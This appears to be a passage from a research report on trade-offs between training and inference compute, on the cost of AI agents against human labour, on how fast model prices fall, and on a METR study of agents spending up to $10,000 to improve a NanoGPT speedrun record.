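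Sardana and colleagues assumed one answer per request. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, added repeated sampling. For fixed training and inference budgets, they asked which model size, amount of data and number of samples k would work best. By the FLOP rules, k samples from a model with N parameters take 2Nk FLOP per token, so a model a tenth the size gets ten times as many samples on the same inference budget. They fitted two formulas to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. One adds a term G/k^γ to the Chinchilla law, and the other predicts coverage from a beta distribution of problem difficulty. Under both formulas, the best model is much smaller and trained on far more data than under the Chinchilla law.

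They then tested the forecast by training 21 overtrained models. The table gives coverage for some of the tasks. Every case used 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP of training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP of inference per token.

| Task | Best overtrained model | Chinchilla-style model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (predicting a missing word) | 49.9% (37M parameters) | 27.3% (455M) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37M) | 18.4% (901M) |
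| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84M) | 5.8% (901M) |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.14% (149M) | 0.07% (611M) |
| SciQ (science questions), after fine-tuning | 56.1% (149M) | 29.0% (901M) |

On LAMBADA, the 37-million-parameter model had 27 samples and the 455-million-parameter model had two. The small models outperformed the larger ones on all eight tasks. Roberts and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on three of the tasks, and the small models still did better, although the best amount of overtraining was somewhat lower.

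Some of the comparisons make the small models look better than they are. By the 6-FLOP rule, a 901-million-parameter model trained within this budget saw only about five tokens per parameter, well under the recommended 20. The larger model was close to that ratio on only one of the eight tasks, LAMBADA. All the scores also measure coverage, which favours the model with more samples, and the 2-FLOP rule leaves out the memory traffic that disadvantaged small models in Sadhukhan and colleagues' work. The training and inference budgets are separate, so the experiment shows how best to use a given amount of each but not how much of one replaces the other.

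### Stopping training early

Another way to save training compute is to keep the model's size fixed and train it on less data. *FLOP-Efficient Training* (Amer, Dialameh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for when to stop. During training, a program fits a curve to the scores so far to forecast the final score. It also tests the current model with one, two and four samples per question to estimate how many samples the model would need to match that forecast. Training ends once the partly trained model has matched the forecast in several checks in a row, provided that stopping early would use less compute in total.

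The study's largest saving came from TinyLlama, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters. An early version, trained with 92.44% less compute, slightly outscored the finished model on HumanEval when it had eight attempts per problem and the finished model had one. That is a thirteenfold cut in training compute for eight times the inference compute, or an exchange rate of about 0.8 orders of magnitude of inference compute per order of magnitude of training compute. Counting the sampling done during training reduces the saving to 85.5%.

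That rate is unusually good for two reasons. The score is again coverage, and most of TinyLlama's training barely improved its HumanEval results. Amer and colleagues saved 70% of the training compute through ordinary early stopping, without extra samples, and lost only 1.2 percentage points.

Results with a real method of choosing the answer were weaker. Amer and colleagues gave a 3-billion-parameter model extra training on mathematics and tested it on MATH-500. After 10 billion tokens, it scored 12.9% with four samples and 19.4% with 16, using a vote weighted by a reward model. After 50 billion tokens, it scored 15.1% with a single answer. The exchange rate therefore lies between 0.9 and 1.7, if one counts only the extra training. Even that range is uncertain, because every score is a multiple of 1/93, so the test probably had 93 questions. The difference between 15.1% and 19.4% would then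 be four questions.

Training also affects how much each extra attempt helps. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* uses a simplified model to find the best split of a fixed compute budget between training examples and inference attempts. In general, training should continue until the next unit of compute would help equally in either use. But while training is still steepening the inference curve, it should get more of the budget than a calculation that assumes a fixed slope would give it. A low exchange rate at one stage of training therefore may not hold at another.

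### Comparing released models

Controlled runs of this kind exist only for small models, since nobody outside the leading developers can train a frontier model ten times. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) instead compared already released models, using benchmark scores and token counts from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. It sorted the models into bands by training compute and by tokens used, then averaged the ten best scores in each combination of bands.

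To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, larger-compute models needed 111,300 output tokens, while models with about a tenth of their training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla puts the exchange rate at 1.4 orders of magnitude of inference compute for one of training compute. The two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or just under 1.2 orders of magnitude, but either figure fits Villalobos and Atkinson's rule of thumb. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models with a tenth of the training compute needed about ten times as many tokens.

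In every release period, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens. Over time, the plateau rose and the number of tokens needed to reach it generally grew, while the gain from each tenfold increase in tokens showed no clear trend. McFadyen and colleagues measured a different kind of plateau. Their curves follow the same attempts as the budget grows and keep the best score so far, so they can flatten but never fall. In Ruiloba Portilla's graphs, each part of the line comes from different models. The models that wrote the most tokens were often not the best, so a plateau could appear even if every model was still improving with more tokens.

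The exchange rate has a similar problem, because the models in the two bands differ in much more than training compute, including when and how their developers trained them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or by a factor of 7.6 in six months. If the models with less training were on average half a year newer, better methods would have made up for most of their tenfold disadvantage, and the measured rate would greatly understate how much inference compute is needed to replace training compute. If they were older, the rate would overstate the amount needed. The institute's estimate can't simply be subtracted to correct for this, because it compares models by their scores and so may include some of the gains from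 longer reasoning.

Ruiloba Portilla acknowledges that the training figures for most closed models are estimates and that tokens are an imprecise measure of compute. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling. The agreement with the older rule of thumb is mildly encouraging, but 1.4 is not a measured constant.

A cleaner comparison in the same work uses two open models that OpenAI released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger model had nine times the training compute and scored higher on every benchmark at any number of tokens. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, it gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller model from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. Larger models generally benefited more on harder benchmarks, so the exchange rate is worse for the small model on the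 tasks where extra capability would be most valuable. Each of these gains was estimated from only two settings, low and high reasoning effort.

There is some theoretical support for this pattern. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified model in which one can spend compute on more training data or on more candidate answers for a reward model to choose from. Extra candidates are better only if the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, and their advantage shrinks as the task gets harder. In Snell and colleagues' comparison at equal FLOP, the larger model likewise did better on the hardest questions.

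How far inference compute can substitute for training compute matters for proposals to regulate AI by training compute. MIRI has proposed an international ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and Ord has raised the possibility that heavy inference could make a model below such a limit perform like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. At an exchange rate of 1.4, closing that gap would take about 16,000 times as much inference compute (4.2 orders of magnitude). Ruiloba Portilla doubts that even this much would work, because scores level off first, and is more concerned about developers using inference to generate data for training the next model. The developer then pays for the inference once and keeps the gain, instead of paying for it with every answer.

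### How the number of uses decides

An exchange rate says how much more each answer will cost, but the total also depends on how many answers people will want. The saving in training is used up after

answers = training compute saved / extra inference compute per answer

Training the same 70-billion-parameter model on 1.5 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion saves 5.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the exchange rate is 1.4, each answer then needs 25 times the compute. A 10,000-token answer used to take 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the extra is 24 times that, or 3.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. After about 170 million answers, the extra inference compute equals the training compute saved.

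| Answers over the model's life | Total FLOP, full training | Total FLOP, a tenth of the training | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 0.7 × 10²⁴ | Less training, by a factor of 9.5 |
| 100 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | Less training, by a factor of 1.6 |
| 170 million | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | About equal |
| 1 billion | 7.7 × 10²⁴ | 35.6 × 10²⁴ | Full training, by a factor of 4.6 |
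| 10 billion | 20 × 10²⁴ | 351 × 10²⁴ | Full training, by a factor of 17 |

A service with a million requests a day would reach the break-even point of 170 million answers in less than six months, and one with a billion a day would reach it in about four hours. A research group that wants a few thousand difficult proofs would never reach it. The break-even point also depends heavily on the exchange rate. It is 450 million answers if each one takes 10 times as much compute, 310 million at 14 times (the ratio of Ruiloba Portilla's token counts) and 41 million at 100 times.

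The break-even point would come later if the developer also shrank the model. Suppose the tenfold cut in training compute came equally from parameters and data, with each falling by a factor of 3.2. If an answer still took 25 times as many tokens, it would take only about eight times the compute, because the smaller model uses less compute per token. The extra inference compute would then equal the compute saved in training after about 590 million answers.

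Amer and colleagues give the same condition in tokens:

tokens served ≤ 6(1 − r)/(λ − 1) × training tokens

Here r is the share of the original training compute that remains, λ is the factor by which inference compute increases, and the tokens served are those that single answers would have used. The 6 assumes that a training token takes six times as much compute as an inference token. By the FLOP rules in the first section, the ratio is three, and with 3 in place of 6 the formula gives the 170 million answers above. The published limits are therefore about twice as high as they should be. The most striking limit, 70 billion answers of 1,024 tokens before the extra inference compute uses up the training compute saved, also assumes that λ is only 1.2. Drawing eight samples per question raises λ to about 8, which lowers the limit to about 2 billion answers with the factor of six and about 1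 billion with the factor of three.

A developer who can forecast demand could choose any point on the curve, not just a tenfold cut in training compute. Epoch AI derives that if saving β orders of magnitude of training compute requires α orders of magnitude more inference compute, total compute is lowest when training's share of it is α/(α + β). A very small move along the curve cuts training compute by a percentage proportional to β and raises inference compute by a percentage proportional to α, so the total stops falling when β times the training compute equals α times the inference compute. If saving one order of magnitude of training compute requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute, the best split is 58% for training and 42% for all the answers together.

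For a billion answers from the example model, full training takes up 82% of total compute. The plan that uses the least compute cuts training by 39% and roughly doubles the compute per answer, which reduces the total by 14%. The tenfold cut in training was therefore much too large. Above about 3.2 billion answers, the developer should instead train the model for longer than the full training run.

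All of this requires a forecast of demand before training starts, as Sardana and colleagues point out for their own method. It also requires the curve to continue far enough. For a million answers, the formula gives a 29-fold cut in training compute and 111 times the compute per answer. That is beyond the range Villalobos and Atkinson gave for repeated sampling when answers can't be checked easily, so a model with so little training might not reach the required score.

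## What AI agents cost beside human labour, and how fast prices fall

A company deciding whether to give work to an AI agent usually compares the agent's bill with a person's wages, whereas a developer choosing between more training and more inference compares two uses of the same chips. According to METR, the length of the tasks that the best agents complete half the time, measured by how long the tasks take people, grew from a few seconds with GPT-2 to a few hours by late 2025. Forecasters often extend that trend to tasks that take days or weeks, but it doesn't show what the agents cost to run.

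### Ord's hourly cost

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (Ord, December 2025) proposes measuring an agent's "hourly" cost, which is the cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon divided by the length of that horizon in human working hours. For example, an agent that spends $30 on a task that would take an engineer three hours costs $10 an hour, however long it runs. If horizons and costs per task both triple each year, the hourly cost stays the same. If costs grow faster than horizons, the best agents become worse value compared with people, even as their capabilities improve.

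METR's total spending couldn't answer the question, because METR runs each agent until its performance stops improving, and often well past that point. Ord used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 instead. It plots the time horizon each agent reaches against the amount it may spend per task. Both axes are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a line with a slope of 1. Human engineers follow roughly such a line, at $120 an hour at best. The agents' curves rise steeply and then flatten, and Ord marked two points on each:

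- The sweet spot is where the agent's hourly cost is lowest. Below it, doubling the spending more than doubles the horizon, and above it, less than doubles it.
- The saturation point is where 10% more spending extends the horizon by only 1%. Ord admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

Costs at the sweet spot ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for o3. Costs rose a lot as agents approached the limit of what they could do, with Grok 4 reaching $13 an hour at the start of its final plateau. The last two columns below are calculated from Ord's hourly figures.

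| Agent | Task length | Hourly cost | Cost of one task | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45 minutes | $13 | $10 | $90 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours | $120 | $240 | $240 |
| o3 | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 | $180 |

GPT-5 cost about 25 times as much to run on a task 2.7 times as long. An agent also fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, part of METR's trend comes from growth in spending that can't continue, and practical use of agents will increasingly lag behind that trend.

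Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so much more expensive than the others. METR seemed to have estimated their prices from those of o1, an expensive older model, so the true costs could be several times lower. The rise in hourly cost depends largely on o3 and GPT-5, so any error in their prices would affect the trend as well as the cost levels. A second METR chart, which measures tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the rest, though longer horizons still go with more spending. Ord also had data on only a few models and did not fit a trend line.

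### Larger tasks or a larger share of the human cost

An AI agent's bill can grow without the agent becoming worse value. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (Greenblatt, 2026) separates two reasons for a growing bill. The agent may be doing larger tasks, which would also cost more if a human did them, or it may be spending more as a fraction of the human cost of the same task. Greenblatt would call only the second "inference scaling". The figures below are invented and assume that human labour costs $120 an hour.

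| Case | Task length | Human cost | Agent cost | Agent's share of human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 hour | $120 | $3.60 | 3% |
| Larger task, same efficiency | 8 hours | $960 | $28.80 | 3% |
| Larger task through inference scaling | 8 hours | $960 | $480 | 50% |

In the second row, the bill is eight times as high, but the agent is as good value as before, and the same step could happen again. In the third row, the agent's cost has risen 17-fold as a share of the human cost, and another such rise would make it more than eight times the human cost.

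Greenblatt expects an agent's costs to grow in line with a human's up to some task length, beyond which each further increase in length costs more and more. Better models push that point towards longer tasks. In work that is easy to check, such as formal proofs, there may also be a wide range of task lengths over which doubling the time horizon takes eight times the inference compute. Because the human cost only doubles, the ratio of the agent's cost to the human's then rises fourfold with each doubling. An agent that starts at 3% of the human cost would match it after about two and a half doublings, on tasks roughly six times as long.

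Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 came from AI completing larger tasks at a similar fraction of the human cost, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the graphs in the post use made-up data, so they illustrate the kinds of growth and aren't evidence of which was happening.

Ord replied in the comments on Greenblatt's post that the early part of some curves on METR's chart is even steeper than Greenblatt assumed, with the horizon growing as about the fifth power of spending. Newer models also don't beat older ones at every budget, since the curves for o1, o3 and GPT-5 cross. Even where a newer model is better at every budget, its sweet spot can have a higher hourly cost. Ord thought there was probably a harmless kind of inference growth and a problematic kind, but he wasn't sure Greenblatt had found the right way to tell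 them apart.

Greenblatt answered that METR's curves come from cutting runs off early, so they don't show the best an agent could do on a small budget. An agent that leaves part of the task until its budget has nearly run out, as GPT-5 did, will look useless at any lower budget. Ord agreed that this was a good point. The objection weakens the sweet-spot figures in particular, and the cut-offs may also explain part of the very steep early rise.

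### What individual runs cost

A 2026 reanalysis on the blog of Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where Greenblatt works, used METR's records of individual runs instead of the chart. For each model, it covered completed tasks whose length was within about a quarter of the model's 50% horizon. It estimated the cost of each run from its token count and divided that by what a human would cost for the same task. The median ratio was roughly 3% for current frontier models, and it had not risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

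The reanalysis also estimated how fast horizons grow if users limit spending to a set fraction of the human cost. It fitted one curve to the chance that a model completes a task of a given length, and another to the chance that a successful run stays under the limit. Multiplying the two gives the chance of an affordable success, and the affordable horizon is the longest task for which that chance is at least 50%. This horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with no limit and with limits as low as 1/32 of the human cost ($3.75 an hour for an engineer who costs $120 an hour). The strictest limits excluded some models, but enough recent ones met them for the trend to continue.

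At that pace, horizons grow 12- to 16-fold in a year. If the cost ratio stays at 3%, the cost of a task at the horizon grows just as fast, from $3.60 for a one-hour task to about $50 for a 14-hour task a year later. Total bills can therefore rise more than tenfold a year while agents stay just as cheap relative to human labour.

Ord's much higher figures come mainly from how METR's chart treats budgets. The chart applies the same spending limit to every task, and a run that reaches the limit unfinished counts as a failure. The time horizon is fitted to results on tasks of all lengths, so successes on four-hour tasks help produce a two-hour horizon, and the limit has to be high enough to pay for some of those longer tasks. Ord divides this limit by two hours, although most two-hour tasks cost far less.

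GPT-5, for example, completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, but its horizon reached that range only when the spending limit was above $10. Even $10 is only about 2% of the human cost of a four-hour task. When the reanalysis applied Ord's method to its own data, it got hourly costs of $5 to $59, depending on the model, which were 9 to 64 times the median hourly cost of successful tasks near each model's horizon. An error that varies this much between models could create a false trend or hide a real one.

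The reanalysis has its own weakness, since it mainly counts successful runs. Suppose half of an agent's attempts succeed and cost $3 each, while the other half fail and cost $30 each. The median success costs $3, but the user pays an average of $33 per completed task. Including failed runs raised the median ratio for o1-preview, o1 and o3, but made little difference for most other models. That small difference is reassuring, although a minority of very expensive failures might not show up in a median.

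Agents may also succeed mostly on tasks that are cheap for them. This is probably why the ratio of agent cost to human cost fell as tasks got longer among successful runs. The reanalysis therefore repeated the comparison at each model's 80% horizon, where most attempts succeed and this selection can have less effect. Agents still cost much less than humans, and the ratio showed no upward trend.

The dollar figures are also approximate. METR's data give only a total token count for each run, so the figures are based on the assumption that half the tokens were input and half output. This roughly matched the few tasks with recorded costs. Differences in the software around the models could also affect the comparison, but they would have to change costs several-fold to hide a noticeable trend. On balance, the reanalysis is better evidence than the chart because it covers more and newer models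 and uses the cost of actual runs. The absence of an upward trend is more certain than the figure of 3%.

### Retries and human review

A low cost per attempt makes retrying practical, but only up to a point. For example, each attempt by an agent might cost 3% of the human cost, with a free checker to recognise success. If the agent is equally likely to fail in each hour of work, its chance of success halves each time the task grows by the agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

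| Task length, in time horizons | Chance of success | Expected cost, as a share of human cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 6% |
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 12% |
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 48% |
| 6 | 1 in 64 | 192% |

The agent breaks even with a human on tasks about five times as long as its horizon. A tenfold price cut would raise this only to about 8.4 times, so longer horizons matter more than lower prices for very long tasks. If agents fail mostly at the start of a task, their chance of success falls more slowly as tasks get longer, and retrying remains worthwhile on longer tasks.

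Checking most work costs money. METR's note on metrics mentions an approach from OpenAI's GDPval test of professional tasks that adds the cost of expert review and human rework to the cost of the model. Review and rework can easily cost more than the model. For example, if an agent does an hour-long task for $3.60 and an engineer who costs $120 an hour spends ten minutes checking it, the check costs $20.

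According to *My picture of the present in AI*, a 2026 post, the best models do so well on METR's original tasks that the 50% time horizon has become unreliable for them. When work is easy and cheap to check, according to the post, agents with specialised software and a lot of inference compute can often complete tasks that would take the best human experts many months, for much less than the experts would cost. This fits the low cost ratios in METR's data, but the post gives a general assessment rather than recorded costs.

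### How fast the price of a given capability falls

Epoch AI objected in February 2026 that all the models on Ord's chart were among the best available when they came out, so the chart doesn't show how their abilities later became cheaper. Costs can fall because developers train smaller models to imitate a larger one's reasoning (distillation) or train models to reason more briefly, and because serving software and chips keep improving.

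On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 reached the same score with about 5 million. That is 8.6 times fewer tokens, but each one cost more, so the total cost fell by a factor of about 3. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold in a year. Epoch AI's very rough estimate is that costs overall fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

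Epoch AI gives reasons to expect prices to fall more slowly in future. Below some size, a model is probably too small to be a good general agent, however well its developer distils it. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and tend to do better on benchmarks than on other tasks, so benchmark-based price data may give too optimistic a picture of prices for ordinary work.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) made a more systematic estimate in *The Price of Progress*. They combined archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens each model used on three benchmarks to calculate the price of running a whole benchmark. They then estimated how that price changed over time at a fixed score. Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

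| Source | What it measures | Yearly fall in price |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token at equal performance | 9 to 900 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Cost of reaching a given capability | 5 to 10 times, very roughly |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times (2.4 to 11.5) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a mock AIME | 11.7 times (5.3 to 25.9) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running SWE-bench Verified | 4.7 times (0.7 to 32) |

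The ranges in brackets are 90% confidence intervals. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, had only 13 data points, so its interval is wide enough to include a price increase.

Much of the difference between the highest and lowest estimates comes from the unit of price they use. If the price per token falls to a hundredth but the model writes 20 times as many tokens, each answer costs a fifth as much. Price per token doesn't account for the long reasoning traces of recent models, which is why Epoch AI now considers its 2025 estimate poor evidence. That estimate also started in April 2023, when prices may have been falling unusually fast.

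How fast prices fall also depends on the performance level, so no single rate applies to every user. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold per year for the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores, but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. When they included all models rather than just the best-value ones, the falls shrank to 3.8-fold on GPQA Diamond and 7-fold on the mock AIME.

### What makes prices fall

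Prices can fall without models using less compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimated how much competition lowered prices by comparing all models with open-weight ones, which sell at close to cost because many companies can host them. They then divided the remaining price drop by the improvement in hardware and attributed the rest to better algorithms. The three factors multiply to give the total price drop.

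| Benchmark | Total fall per year | Competition | Hardware | Algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3 times | 1.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| Mock AIME | 11.7 times | 2.5 | 1.4 | 3.3 |

The factor of about 3 for algorithms is the most relevant for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips, since the laboratory gains nothing from lower profit margins or from chips it doesn't have. This estimate may be slightly too low. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, a factor of 1.43, but the title of the source they cite gives a 30% improvement in performance per dollar, a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 would raise the algorithmic factor to about 3.5, though this difference is much smaller than the width of the confidence intervals.

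Their definition of algorithms also includes distillation and better training data, so some of the saving may come from additional training compute, as it does when developers overtrain small models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the same point about the price falls of 9 to 900 times, which combine the effects of hardware, pricing and training compute used to make inference cheaper. Its own estimate of efficiency progress gives half the weight to the GPQA figure of 3.2 and divides the rest among three other measures.

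Serving still appears to be getting more efficient. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing capacity could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

### Prices in late 2026

Artificial Analysis runs new models on a common set of tests, its Intelligence Index, and publishes the average cost per task. The results below are from September 2026, use one version of the index, and come from the company's announcement of that version and its *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The two approximate costs are calculated from published ratios.

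| Model | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 | $7.63 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, standard price | 53 | $3.98 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 52 | about $0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | about $2.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | $1.40 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 42 | $0.25 |

For almost the same score, the most expensive model cost ten times as much as the cheapest. Prices at a given level of performance also fall in jumps. In early September, Astra was the cheapest way to score 53, at $3.26. By the end of the month, GPT-6.1 Sol could score 52 for less than a quarter of that. Annualising that three-week drop would give an absurd rate, which is another reason to distrust estimates from short periods.

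New flagship models often cost more to use than the ones they replace. OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token for Astra as for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Artificial Analysis, Astra used fewer tokens, so the cost per task rose by only about 60%, and it scored six points higher on the company's index. On the company's coding tests, Astra used a third as many tokens, and the cost per task rose by about 15%. Something similar happened among cheaper models. *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted that Gemini 3.5 Flash cost more to run through the index than Gemini 3.1 Pro, although Google had used the name "Flash" for a cheaper tier.

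The last few points can be especially expensive. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that Neon scored 61 at its extra-high effort setting and cost $6.44 per task. At the high setting, Neon scored 60, the same as Gemini 4 Carbon, for less than half of Carbon's $7.76 per task. Going from 60 to 61 therefore raised Neon's cost by at least 66%.

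On coding tasks in the same release, Neon cost $6.86 per task, Claude Opus 5.5 $12.61 and Claude Fable 5.2 $15.47, and their scores were within a point of one another. At $120 an hour, these amounts buy three to eight minutes of an engineer's time, so all three models are cheaper per attempt on any task that would take an engineer more than eight minutes. Even so, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks are already not valuable enough to justify paying for Fable 5.2. Their benchmark therefore covers fields such as chip design and finance, where better answers are worth more.

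The cost of running one index is hard to track over several years because the tests keep changing. *Gemini Takes the Lead* reports that early in 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro outscored Claude Opus 4.6, which had 53 points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 30 on the September version. Running the whole index in early 2026 cost $892 for Gemini and $2,486 for Opus. These totals can't be compared with later ones, which cover different and harder tasks.

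Comparisons over a few months are somewhat safer. In June, Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5 a leading score of 60 on its index, at $3.25 per task. By early September, Artificial Analysis' *Google has released Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) listed a score of 59 at $0.58 per task. The cost had fallen by more than four-fifths within three months, but $0.58 was a discounted price, and the index may have changed in between. At the low end of the market, a chart that the developer Simon Willison discussed in August put DeepSeek V4 Flash at a score of 50 for about $0.028 per task, a tenth of the cost of models with similar or lower scores.

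### Why the newest capability can still become more expensive

The best available performance can become more expensive even as the price of last year's performance falls. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the top-scoring model on their benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In their example, if the price of inference falls tenfold but the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the best available performance becomes ten times as expensive.

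The benchmark questions stayed the same, so the increase came from more expensive inference, not from the larger tasks Greenblatt describes. The increase is consistent with flat cost ratios on METR's tasks, since those ratios cover a different kind of work and are measured at each model's own horizon. A cost can also rise quickly and still be far below a human expert's.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much of the progress in scores coincided with higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, holding the cost of running the benchmark fixed cut the rate of improvement roughly in half. The effect was smaller on the other two benchmarks. But the GPQA Diamond estimate comes from 53 data points for the best-value models. Among the seven models that set a new record on that benchmark, controlling for price made no difference to the trend. With so few models, and with later ones tending to have higher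 prices, it is hard to separate the effect of price from that of release date.

If a new AI capability first costs R times as much as human labour and its cost falls by a factor of d each year, it stays more expensive than human labour for log R / log d years.

| First cost, relative to a human | Wait if prices fall fivefold a year | Wait if prices fall tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | none | none |
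| 3 times | 8 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 12 months |
| 100 times | 34 months | 24 months |

If new capabilities always arrived at ten times the human cost, practical use would always lag the record by 12 to 17 months. Ord's prediction that the lag will grow requires the starting ratio of agent cost to human cost to keep rising. METR's runs show no such rise for software tasks, where agents started well below the human cost. The lag is more likely to matter for results at the limit of what a model can do, such as a record score that takes thousands of dollars of inference per problem. Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task in 2024 to run o3 at high effort on the ARC-AGI puzzles. Most people can solve such puzzles in minutes.

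## AI research runs with the full bill counted

Inference accounts for nearly all of an agent's bill on most of the tasks in the previous section. Machine-learning research has a second cost, because an agent has to test its ideas by training models, and the GPUs for those experiments can cost more than the agent itself. In a study published in July 2026, METR counted both costs using the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest.

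Contestants in the speedrun train a language model with 124 million parameters on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They try to reach a fixed prediction error as quickly as possible, and can change the model's design, the training method and the code. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. The contest is tiny compared with frontier training, but some of its results carry over. Muon, a rule for updating a model's parameters, began as a speedrun entry and is now widely used. METR (2026) pointed out in an earlier note that a leaderboard with many contributors and a long history also shows roughly how much human effort progress takes.

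### What a 1% speed-up costs in human labour

METR interviewed two prolific contributors about six of their records. The six took about 142 hours and together produced a 9.8% improvement, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each record from its code and discussion. The estimates were too low for the six records with known hours, so METR multiplied every estimate by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

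The rate of progress stayed about the same while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, so the study treats human progress as a straight line. This surprised the researchers, who had expected improvements to get harder to find.

The estimate could be much too low. It leaves out the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records, and the time one contributor spent thinking about ideas and discussing them. That time came to about 500 hours over a year according to the study's appendix, though the main text mentions only several days. Spread over that contributor's 18 records, 500 hours is about 28 hours each, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work on each of the six records.

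The human figure also excludes GPU costs, but they matter less. The two contributors each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs for all their records, or about $240 to $320 per record, compared with $3,600 for the 24 hours of labour each record took.

### Six runs of up to $10,000

METR then had six models try to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 on API calls and GPU time over five days, and could run experiments in parallel on 32 H100s.

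The study summarizes each run by its expenditure horizon, the budget above which a human would achieve more than the agent. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero. Both agents logged progress, but it disappeared when the researchers re-ran the final programs. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries many variants will tend to keep some that were just lucky. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest, with a real speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300 and a speed-up of about 1%. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 would have bought a speed-up of about 4%.

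The speedrun's maintainer reviewed these two models' changes and judged about 70% of the ideas good enough to merge into the public code. Those ideas accounted for only about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. Counting only those ideas, the speed-ups were roughly 0.9% and 0.5%. The maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but particularly liked a faster data loader, which GPT-5.5 designed after measuring how long each training step took. One rejected change froze part of the network when the error was within about 0.001 of the target, which is too specific to this contest to be useful elsewhere.

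Some features of the test could bias the results. The starting record already included at least one AI-generated improvement, which may have left less for the agents to find. On the other hand, OpenAI and Anthropic haven't said whether they train their models on the speedrun, and such training would make the agents look better. The researchers discarded earlier runs that started from a 2024 record because the models appeared to remember later records. They found no sign of this in runs that started from the March 2026 record.

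### Experiments took most of the money

In most of the runs, experiments made up about 70 to 90% of the cost, which leaves $1,000 to $3,000 for inference in a $10,000 run. If the run used its whole budget, Opus 4.8's speed-up cost about $6,700 per 1%, compared with $2,500 for humans. If only inference were counted, the speed-up would have cost about $700 to $2,000 per 1%, which is less than the human rate.

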